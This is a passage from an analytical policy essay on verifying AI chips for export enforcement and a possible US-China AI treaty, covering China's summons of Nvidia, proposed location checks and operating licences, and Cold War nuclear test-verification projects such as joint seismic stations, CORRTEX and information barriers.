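The CAC cited the American proposals in its statement, and Geopolitechs considers them its key reason for summoning Nvidia. Yuyuan Tantian also cited the bill. These citations show that Chinese officials had noticed the proposals and found them useful, but not that they would have left Nvidia alone otherwise. Because the laws behind the summons apply to security risks, the CAC would have needed a security argument even if it had wanted to protect Huawei's sales or gain an advantage in trade talks, and the American lawmakers' proposals had just provided one.

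China's suspicion of American technology is also much older than the bill, so the location proposals can't have caused it. The CAC cited possible product vulnerabilities when it opened the Micron review, two years before Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Lee, Amin and Lun note in *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says* that Beijing had complained for years about alleged American surveillance. In 2018, within weeks of American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE, Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain core technologies such as semiconductors by buying or begging for them.

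Support for domestic chipmakers explains the later restrictions better than fear of tracking does. An order for 300,000 H20s could have taken a lot of business from Huawei, whose Ascend 910B already had more raw computing power than the H20, according to Wang Xinxi. Chinese companies nevertheless valued the H20's memory bandwidth and Nvidia's software. The ban in state-funded data centres also covered all foreign AI chips, not just one Nvidia product. According to Graylin and colleagues, China's leading developers trained their best models largely on Blackwell-class hardware through partners abroad. Beijing would have reason to discourage this too if tracking were its main concern, but chips abroad pose less danger to Chinese infrastructure, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

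China's actions in the summer of 2025 fit the trade-bargaining explanation better than its later actions do. The summons came two days after the talks in Sweden. The H20's return was part of a deal in which China had agreed to resume shipments of rare-earth minerals, but China's Commerce Ministry denied having asked for the chip. By belittling the H20, Beijing could argue that it owed nothing in return. A trade truce has since lowered tariffs and runs until January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing held back the H200 during that truce. It would have had less reason to do so if the restrictions were only a bargaining tactic.

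American officials also gave China a reason to worry about dependence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had allowed H20 sales again so that China would stay "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also played down the chip's quality, and Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after their remarks. One Chinese commentator, quoted in ThePrint's *China doesn't trust Nvidia chips* (2025), compared the renewed sales to buying a lock from a seller who keeps the master key. The comparison fits both a hidden kill switch and dependence on one supplier, two fears that Chinese critics often combined.

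The dates alone don't show which of these causes led to the summons, because the renewed sales, Lutnick's remark, the security ministry's warning, the AI Action Plan and the trade talks all came in the two or three weeks before it. The summons came 83 days after the Senate bill, but Nvidia could not sell the H20 to China for most of that time, so the delay is only weak evidence that the bill did not trouble the CAC much. The ministry's warning is a small clue because it came before the Action Plan. As Geopolitechs describes it, the warning covered hidden cameras, microphones and data collection, and recommended domestic chips for sensitive posts. So at least one Chinese security agency was publicly warning about foreign chips without relying on the White House plan.

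Events after the summons may have deepened the distrust. On 5 August, the day of Reber's post, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking. Eight days later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. The devices travelled with the shipments and were not part of the chips. Durdu used this distinction to argue that Washington could fight smuggling without building surveillance into the hardware. To a suspicious buyer, however, the devices still showed that American officials would track chips in secret.

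The proposals most likely deepened existing distrust and gave the CAC a public reason to act on it. Beijing has other reasons to limit American chips, so withdrawing the Chip Security Act probably wouldn't reopen the Chinese market to Nvidia, though passing it could make matters worse. In 2025, Geopolitechs thought a formal security review of Nvidia would remain likely if Washington kept pushing location verification and the company failed to convince the CAC. Such a review would reveal more about what Chinese officials fear in the chips than the summons did, especially if its technical findings were published.

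## Can a tool built for export enforcement later serve a treaty?

The United States will probably use chip verification against smugglers long before there is a treaty to verify. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act this month, the Commerce Department will have until about December 2027 to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. American negotiators who later proposed on-chip verification to China would be offering a technology that their government had used to keep chips out of China. The technology would be working by then, which could help the negotiators, but its history could also lead China to reject the offer.

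### A rehearsal at someone else's expense

The main reasons to start with exports are time and money. By the estimates given earlier, chip firms would need five and a half to eight years to develop verification features and get them into enough of the chips in use. If they waited for a signed agreement to begin, nobody could use on-chip features to check compliance with it for most of that time. Export enforcement gives them a reason to start now, and it already has a budget. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in fiscal year 2027, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who don't expect that to close the bureau's resource gap.

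Avellar and Grunewald also point out that a diverted chip is hard to trace or reclaim. Every chip smuggled today could become an undeclared chip that treaty inspectors have to look for later. There may be many such chips. The Institute for Progress has forecast that smuggling would supply 7% of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

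Enforcement would test inspection procedures as well as chips. In the inspections Avellar and Grunewald describe, the data centre first sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks, its delivery logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors check those credentials, compare serial numbers on a random sample of chips, look for tampered labels and probe the machines to confirm that they work. Cheaper checks help decide which sites the inspectors visit. Landmark servers continuously time the chips' replies, and an unusual reading can lead to a video inspection or a visit.

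American and Chinese inspectors could follow much the same routine at declared sites. They would also have years of records showing how often honest data centre operators lose paperwork or miss a ping, which a laboratory prototype can't provide.

But a smuggling ring is a much weaker opponent than a state. Avellar and Grunewald consider a mechanism useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some smugglers get through. They expect document checks to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication, and warn that someone could fake a remote video inspection with AI. Success against smugglers would therefore be little evidence that the same checks could catch a government hiding a training run.

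Aarne and Petrie expect that the first FlexHEG devices may be improvised for particular chips, perhaps without trying to make them trustworthy to other countries. They doubt that rival states would accept such a system for long, because worries about attacks would grow. Chip companies also tend to build security functions into their own processors, which would make it hard for governments to have other manufacturers copy them. Aarne and Petrie think an international body would start with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology while it worked on a permanent one. A tool developed against smugglers could serve during that period.

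The Chip Security Act might not lead to a test of any on-chip feature, since audits could satisfy it. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March 2026 text does not require its periodic audits to be random, so an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. A treaty would need surprise visits, so experience with scheduled ones would be of limited use.

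China might not learn much from the American trials either. BIS would have good reason to keep any weaknesses secret, since smugglers would read a published report too. Chinese negotiators would then have to take Washington's word that the tool worked.

### Why China might see coercion

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thinks building enforcement into chips could make buyers trust American technology less. Its paper *The Architecture of AI Leadership* compares chips with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry that the United States could control the jet through its software. If allies react this way, a rival is likely to react more strongly. CSIS expects Beijing to present even limited tracking as American overreach and use it to justify investment in Chinese chips,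 and cites the H20 summons as an early example.

CSIS's argument is about markets and diplomacy, but it extends fairly easily to treaties. Just as a customer who distrusts a chip can buy another one, a government that distrusts a treaty's verification tool can refuse to sign, or sign and keep its most important work on chips that don't report.

The Chip Security Act would also write the tool's original purpose into law. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, requires a mechanism that shows whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", which in practice mainly means China. Nvidia has described its own tracking requirement similarly, saying its new safeguards were meant to combat smuggling and diversion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If Washington later offered China the same Nvidia software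 as a tool of mutual transparency, Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that its purpose had changed.

The evidence for this argument is weaker than it looks. The governments that reconsidered the F-35 also cited rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy, so their decisions don't show how much the software mattered. China's suspicion of American technology predates the location proposals, and Beijing limits American chips partly to help its own chipmakers, so enforcement may do little further damage to trust.

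A government may also accept monitoring that applies to both sides, even if it resents monitoring that applies only to its own. The United States has not publicly offered China a reciprocal system, so it is unknown how China would respond.

### From reporting a location to needing permission

China would have much more reason to fear coercion if American chips needed permission to run. Representative Bill Foster plans to propose such a requirement next year. His bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* describes a valid licence as a condition for running the chip. Under the Chip Security Act, by contrast, officials would learn that a chip was somewhere it should not be but would not be able to disable it.

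Foster has wanted both features since at least May 2025, when he told Reuters that regulators should stop chips from booting up unless they are properly licensed under the export controls. A location check reveals a theft only after it has happened, and the stolen chip keeps working, whereas a chip that stops when its licence expires is worth little to a smuggler.

Suppose Nvidia or the Commerce Department signs a 90-day licence for a chip in Johor. The chip checks the signature and runs. A reseller then moves the chip to Shenzhen, where nobody will renew the licence, so the chip stops working within three months. An honest owner in Johor would notice the licence only if a renewal failed. Foster has yet to introduce the bill, so it is unclear who would sign the licences, how long they would last, and whether chips in American data centres would need them too.

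Such a law would make it much harder for Nvidia to reassure China. When the Chinese regulator complained of "remote shutdown" technology in 2025, Nvidia could reply that its chips had no kill switch. If operating licences were compulsory, the company could only promise that nobody would misuse the power to withhold them.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have stressed that it requires no kill switch. But if Congress adopted operating licences a year or two after location checks, a treaty's promise to use chips only for reporting would look temporary. A firmware update might be enough to add the licences.

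In a crisis over Taiwan, Washington could within weeks stop Chinese data centres that relied on American chips, by refusing to renew their licences.

Aarne and Petrie, who see uses for enforceable hardware rules, recognise this danger. They suggest that each bloc could build the protective enclosures for the other bloc's chips, since it would want them to be hard to break open. But they advise against letting a rival build the security processor inside, because the rival could plant a flaw in the processor's licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the chips.

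Joint control of the licences would offer limited help. If either government could renew a licence alone, each could keep its own chips running during a forbidden training run, so the licences would not enforce the treaty. If both had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. A third party could settle disputes, but both governments would have to trust it with the power to stop their data centres.

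Foster's bill has better prospects than it would have had a year ago. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Foster, a Democrat, says support among his colleagues has grown since the November scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that is under investigation for alleged smuggling and denies wrongdoing. Democrats would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

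### Do the controls give China a reason to sign?

A verification tool can serve a treaty only if one is signed, and some defenders of the export controls argue that the controls make this more likely. While China is short of advanced chips, it may expect to lose an unrestricted race and prefer to accept limits under a treaty. If Washington lifted the controls first, China would have more computing power and less reason to sign. These defenders would therefore ease the controls only as part of an agreement. They add that the controls have already done most of their diplomatic damage since 2022 and that lifting them wouldn't undo it.

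Critics reply that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, but China trusts it very little. They argue that withdrawing a hostile measure may not fully restore trust but does more good than keeping the measure.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *N* be the value to China of carrying on without an agreement, *A* the value of an agreement that the United States keeps, and *p* the chance, in China's judgement, that the United States will keep it. If a broken agreement is worth nothing, China signs when

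*p* × *A* > *N*.

In an invented example, an agreement is worth 100 to China if the United States keeps it and 0 if it doesn't. Having no agreement is worth 60 to China under export controls and 80 without them. If China sees a 70% chance that the United States will keep the agreement, signing is worth 70, so China signs while the controls are in force but not if Washington has already lifted them. If operating licences reduce China's confidence to 50%, signing is worth only 50, and China refuses despite the controls. Lifting the controls first would work only if it raised China's confidence above 80%.

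In effect, defenders of the controls expect Washington's actions to change China's confidence only a little, while critics expect them to change it a lot. Nobody has measured how much they change it. Graylin heard doubts in Shanghai about American promises, which supports the critics, but the requests to take Chinese companies off American lists show that Washington has something China wants.

Other evidence also suggests that China values relief. On 24 November Beijing extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the United States, although its Commerce Ministry had just said that the new American chip rules violated understandings between the two leaders. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China was showing "some patience" and still had many options.

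Chinese companies have also tried to influence the terms on which they can buy chips. In early 2026 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments, and its lawyer Tim Teter then explained their position to American agencies, according to a congressional summary reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. But the companies were bargaining over purchases, and neither their comments nor Beijing's restraint over minerals shows that export controls have brought China closer to accepting limits on its own AI.

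#### How long would the leverage last?

The British think tank Chatham House doubts that chips will remain a reliable chokepoint. Its 2026 paper *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argues that growing demand encourages smuggling, that better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, and that the spread of AI through an economy increasingly matters as much as having the best model. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a high-performing model far more cheaply than its American competitors.

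Chatham House accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources, so its argument shows only that the leverage may fade. In the model, smuggling and better algorithms would gradually raise the value of carrying on without an agreement from 60 back towards 80, which would give Washington a reason to bargain soon.

Washington also has to offer relief that China wants and the president has the power to grant. It began allowing H200 sales without requiring China to limit its AI development. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the reversals on the H20 and H200 as a break from the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable. If the controls are negotiable, Washington can use them in a bargain, but China may also expect relief without accepting any limits on AI.

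Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent acknowledged in remarks quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He attributed this to their efforts to build their own chips, though Beijing's import limits also contribute. Blackwell chips might be more attractive, but if the AI Overwatch Act passes, the president might need Congress to change the law before he could offer them.

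#### Talk, but sign nothing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes the kind of agreement that the leverage is supposed to produce. Its *AI Dialogue with China* supports regular talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels but warns against binding limits, because a country that cheats gains an advantage over one that complies.

R Street Institute cites two failed treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934 and built freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. R Street Institute blames both failures on weak verification and on how little countries lost by breaking the treaties. It says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage,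 and that outsiders could not tell a research programme that complied from one that cheated.

The naval example doesn't fit this explanation well. Japan left openly, so better verification would not have kept it in the treaty. A plan for responding quickly when a member left might have helped. The biological example is much stronger, but the convention had no inspection system, so it is a warning against signing an agreement that nobody can check. It doesn't show that a well-verified agreement would fail.

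Inspectors might also one day count the number of operations in a training run, a little like tonnage. The measure is imperfect because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and no chip yet reports that number securely enough for a treaty. R Street Institute is right that the two countries could not currently verify a limit on operations well, but they could research verification without committing to sign anything.

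### What could separate enforcement from a treaty?

An American inspector working under the agreement on large training runs might visit a declared data centre in Guizhou and find 5,000 Blackwell chips. The United States has licensed no sales of Blackwell chips to China, so somebody probably smuggled them. The agreement doesn't forbid owning them, but BIS would want their serial numbers, which could lead it to the reseller. If China expects the inspector to pass the numbers on, it has a reason to leave the data centre off its list, and the agreement would start with a false inventory.

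#### A legal bar on using the data

Congress could forbid inspectors to share treaty data with BIS, and forbid prosecutors to use it in export cases. China could read the law and watch for prosecutions that followed suspiciously soon after an inspection. But it couldn't see what American officials did with the data in private. BIS might use a chip's serial number as a tip, trace the reseller through shipping records and cite only those records in court. Congress could also repeal the ban after China had declared its data centres.

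It would be safer not to send the serial numbers. Cryptographers have designed signatures that prove a device belongs to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. Some would still reveal whether the owner had counted the same chip twice. Chinese engineers could inspect each message before it left the data centre, though they would need to understand the design well enough to know that the signature didn't secretly contain the serial number. Visiting inspectors could also read the labels on the machines, so China might insist on covering them.

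Persuading Congress to accept such a bar would be hard, because inspectors would have to ignore any smuggled chips they found. BIS could still pursue the smugglers with evidence gathered elsewhere.

#### A different operator

Under a treaty, the international body that Aarne and Petrie propose could take over the checks from BIS and Nvidia. It would also keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres.

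China could check much of this for itself. It would know who employed the inspectors and where the landmark servers were. It could also route every request to its chips through its own gateway and record what the inspectors asked. But a new operator would not solve the problem of the keys if Nvidia still created and certified them.

#### Reciprocal coverage

Reciprocity is easier to check, at least in part, because Chinese inspectors would quickly find out whether they could enter American data centres and query American chips. They would have more trouble confirming that the list of data centres was complete. Export records would be little help with chips sold inside the United States, so China would need factory records and its own intelligence.

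Companies from both countries also use data centres abroad. If the agreement covered only chips on American and Chinese soil, either side could move a large training run to Malaysia.

#### No disabling function

The promise that would matter most for chips in China is also the hardest for China to check. Chinese engineers could look for an operating licence in published firmware but, as explained earlier, they couldn't rule out a hidden circuit.

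Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply one of two security processors in every device, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs did not match. That would stop one bloc from forging an attestation alone. But either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor give the wrong output. A device that raised an alarm and kept running would better protect China from a shutdown.

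### The dialogue from September to December 2026

Published accounts of the American and Chinese talks on AI do not mention any of these safeguards. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may have persuaded people in Washington, but it also gave Beijing a reason to be careful about what it disclosed. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, expected the September talks to cover frontier models, intellectual property theft and the risks of open-source AI.

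The United States and China discussed AI during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent used the meetings to press for a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 25 September the White House announced the channel and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call super intelligence. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) also lists technology transfer licensing among the subjects for further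 discussion. The two governments may therefore have discussed some controls, though apparently separately from AI.

Bessent gave the clearest account of the agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. The agenda included neither verification research nor chip controls. Verification could become relevant if either country wanted to rely on the other's tests, because that country would need proof that the released model was the one tested.

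Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said both leaders saw value in at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those might be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

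The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and according to TechRadar neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On-chip verification would help little, because a chip might report which program it ran but not whether an officer had considered the program's advice before giving an order.

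Around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported continuing disagreements over AI chips and export controls, but there is no public sign that chip controls were part of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January.

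## What happened when earlier rivals built verification tools together?

In 1979 the United States offered to install an American seismic station in the Soviet Union, but its own technology controls then blocked the export of the equipment. The two countries were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could easily detect a large underground explosion, but a small one can look like an earthquake, so a station inside the country would have helped. The American delegation proposed the city of Obninsk. By the time the Soviets accepted a few months later, Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan and Washington had restricted technology transfers in response. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that Washington decided it could not supply the seismographs. However, the *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian shows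 that a transfer of seismic equipment to the Soviet Union was still on officials' agenda in March 1980, so the refusal may have taken longer than *The Politics of Verification* suggests.

Those controls, like today's chip rules, contained no workable exception for verification, even though Washington had not designed them to stop it. When Americans did take seismographs to the Soviet Union seven years later, the two governments were already arguing about whether Moscow was breaking an existing treaty.

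### The argument over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of the waves it sends through the ground. In the 1970s American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

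Seismologists could have narrowed that range by measuring several kinds of wave. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is

*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*).

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. But some of the seismic waves used by the additional methods are weak at long distances, so the improvement depended on having stations inside the Soviet Union.

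A second error would have remained even if the methods had been combined. The American formula came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet test sites weakens them much less, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

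In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific panel accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the readings were consistent with full compliance, because a few high estimates are normal when a country tests close to the limit.

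### A licence in little more than a week

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, approached the Soviet Academy of Sciences directly. On 28 May 1986 the two organizations agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC scientist who conceived the project, wanted to show that verification did not have to be an obstacle to a test ban.

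The instruments needed an American export licence, which NRDC obtained in little more than a week, according to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). At the time, Cochran called this record speed and described the American government as neutral (Los Angeles Times, *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification*, 1986). The first station opened in Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the signing.

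Cochran does not give the licence's conditions. Most of the first instruments were portable equipment on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, which probably made approval easier. The second set cost more than $600,000 and included an American PDP-11/73 computer for each station, and Cochran does not mention whether the computers needed a separate licence. But the government quickly approved the same general kind of equipment it had withheld after the invasion of Afghanistan. The technology was no less sensitive than before, so the change was probably political.

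When the Soviet government resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it insisted that the teams switch off the stations around each test. A military official flew to every station, supervised the shutdown and sealed the instruments. Travel delays made the interruptions longer than planned, and over the first few tests the stations were off about half the time.

The stations could still help settle the argument over yields, even though they had to shut down during Soviet tests. The American government knew the yields of its own tests, so recordings of those tests in Kazakhstan could show how much the ground weakened the waves. A wave loses the same amount of energy between Nevada and Kazakhstan in either direction, so American seismologists could then correct their estimates of Soviet explosions without recording any at close range. The shutdowns also gave NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests,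 which Moscow had never given before.

#### Why the visas took longer

Soviet seismologists had more trouble getting into Nevada than the Americans had getting their instruments into Kazakhstan. In the autumn of 1986 the Reagan administration told the Soviet seismologists they could visit the proposed station sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method of measuring yields. Moscow had not accepted that method and refused to let them attend. Their visas allowed a seven-day stay, so the Soviet and American teams met in California and chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps.

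Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle was among the project's opponents in Washington and criticised it publicly. But the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) also mentions quiet encouragement and help from within the executive branch. The U.S. government evidently licensed the equipment while obstructing the people who were meant to use the corresponding equipment.

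#### A Soviet instrument beside the American one

Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) tell the Soviet side of the joint project to monitor underground nuclear tests in *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*. After seeing the American instruments in Dallas, specialists from Moscow's Institute of Physics of the Earth reported that the best Soviet ones had similar specifications but lagged in technology and readiness for use. The institute and a design bureau in Soviet Georgia then adapted their own digital system, PUSK-2, to run on a Soviet microcomputer. In 1988, a Soviet team ran it next to the American equipment at the station in Deep Springs, California.

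Two independent instruments at one site provide a check that neither government can easily corrupt alone. If the Americans had altered the readings from their recorder, a Soviet recorder a few metres away would have shown the difference. The scientists also set off chemical explosions of known size (10 and 20 tonnes), and both countries' networks recorded them clearly.

Most of the seismology was not new to specialists, as Amramina and Pilipenko concede. The project was valuable because it publicly demonstrated what they already knew, with the other side's scientists present. It also led to a more permanent joint programme, which the US Geological Survey, the Soviet Academy and an American university consortium began in April 1988. The programme planned a network of about 20 stations across the former Soviet Union and sent data from a similar number of American stations in return.

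### Two nuclear explosions to compare the instruments

The US and Soviet governments ran their own test of verification equipment in 1988. Under the Joint Verification Experiment, each country exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from both measured the yield. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

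The Americans wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX. The method works as follows:

1. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb, and lower an electrical cable into it.
2. The bomb explodes, and its shock wave crushes the cable from the nearest point outwards.
3. A recorder at the surface measures how quickly the cable gets shorter, over a few thousandths of a second.
4. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

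For a 150-kiloton bomb about 700 metres underground, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the crushed part of the cable changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons. The inspectors therefore need accurate information from the country whose honesty they are checking.

Each team brought its own instruments to both test sites, so each could check the other's result by measuring the same explosion. The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment from Nevada to Semipalatinsk, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Soviets let the Americans drill the hole with an American rig, to American specifications, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

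In the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismographs, the kind of instrument American officials had called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. These results did not necessarily mean that anyone had cheated. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the highest CORRTEX reading was 16% too large, well within the 30% uncertainty that Washington claimed for the method.

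After the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX, our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). The measurements supported the claim of effectiveness, but they could not by themselves show that the equipment collected no other information.

Van der Vink and Paine also question why Washington preferred CORRTEX. It needs a hole beside the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed this limitation because work on CORRTEX would delay a complete test ban. A study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found that well-calibrated seismic methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX. A verification tool can therefore work as advertised and still help its supplier avoid a stricter agreement.

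The experiment helped end the dispute over the 1974 treaty. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country, and the US Senate consented to ratification that September. Participants also valued the personal contact. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, recalled in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* that trust grew gradually.

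### How can an inspector measure a warhead without learning its design?

Seismographs could stand 200 km from a Soviet test, but an inspector confirming that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead has to put the instrument beside it. In 1989, near Yalta, NRDC and the Soviet Academy tested whether radiation detectors could find warheads aboard ships. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a good detector can identify it, but the same measurements may reveal how the weapon works.

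In 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that inspections offered both reassurance and a chance to spy. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other, addressed the risk of spying by letting the observed country inspect the aircraft's sensors before the flight or require the visitors to use an aircraft it supplied, as Bucknall and colleagues explain.

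An information barrier is the same kind of precaution, used for inspecting a warhead. It consists of a detector and a small computer in a sealed, shielded box. The computer compares the radiation with agreed limits and switches on a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. For example, the limits could require weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass. The inspector sees the light but never the measurements.

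The host country fears that the box that measures the warhead will leak secrets. It might transmit its measurements by radio, store them for later, or encode them in the timing of its green light. The inspector fears that the host has rigged the box to show green for an empty container or a block of ordinary metal. If either side supplies the box, the other has reason to distrust it. Inspecting the box afterwards is also difficult, because its memory may hold secrets once it has measured a real warhead, and the host will not let it leave.

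One solution is to build several identical boxes and choose one at random. Suppose the host supplies ten. The inspector uses one to measure the warhead and takes the other nine away to dismantle. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 90% chance that it is among those nine. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector will have nine rigged boxes to examine. As with chip sampling, this works only if a close examination reveals the tampering.

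#### The Trilateral Initiative and the United Kingdom–Norway project

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on verification equipment together from 1996 to 2002. Under their Trilateral Initiative, the agency would have checked plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its classified properties. Engineers designed equipment that could run in two modes. In open mode, it showed its full measurements of unclassified reference material, so inspectors could see that the detector and software worked. In secure mode, it showed only the result for a classified item, and it shut down if somebody opened it, to reassure the host country. However, a hidden program could behave differently in secure mode. The initiative ended before the agency had used the method to monitor any weapons plutonium.

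Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain may not help it learn how to make them, so the two countries could not simply share the measurements. Their engineers designed an information barrier together and kept it simple enough for both sides to understand every part. In an exercise in Norway, the countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and the British playing inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead.

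Joint design helps with both fears because each side can refuse a component it does not understand. But the two countries in the exercise are allies, and no real warhead was at risk. The exercise showed that the procedure was workable, without showing that Washington and Moscow would trust it.

AI chips would also give out far more information than a green light does. Daley warns that a series of chip attestations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if a rival combines them with power readings and satellite pictures. He argues that the inspected country should be able to verify what the monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. An information barrier comes close to this by producing one answer for each container, but a data centre might have to produce thousands of answers a day.

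### Could an old processor be easier to trust?

Even a simple information barrier needs a processor, and the processor could contain a backdoor. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, then both at Princeton University, proposed using a processor designed before such backdoors were a concern. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer.

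The 6502's designers could hardly have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later. The chip also has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, and they are large enough that enthusiasts have photographed the circuit under a microscope and reconstructed it. An inspector could buy old chips second-hand, and a government would struggle to predict which ones the inspector would choose.

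Using an old chip is a safeguard only if the chip really is old. Someone could put a modern circuit in an old-looking package, so inspectors would still need to open some samples. They would also have to check the memory, the power supply and the detector's electronics, any of which could leak or alter data.

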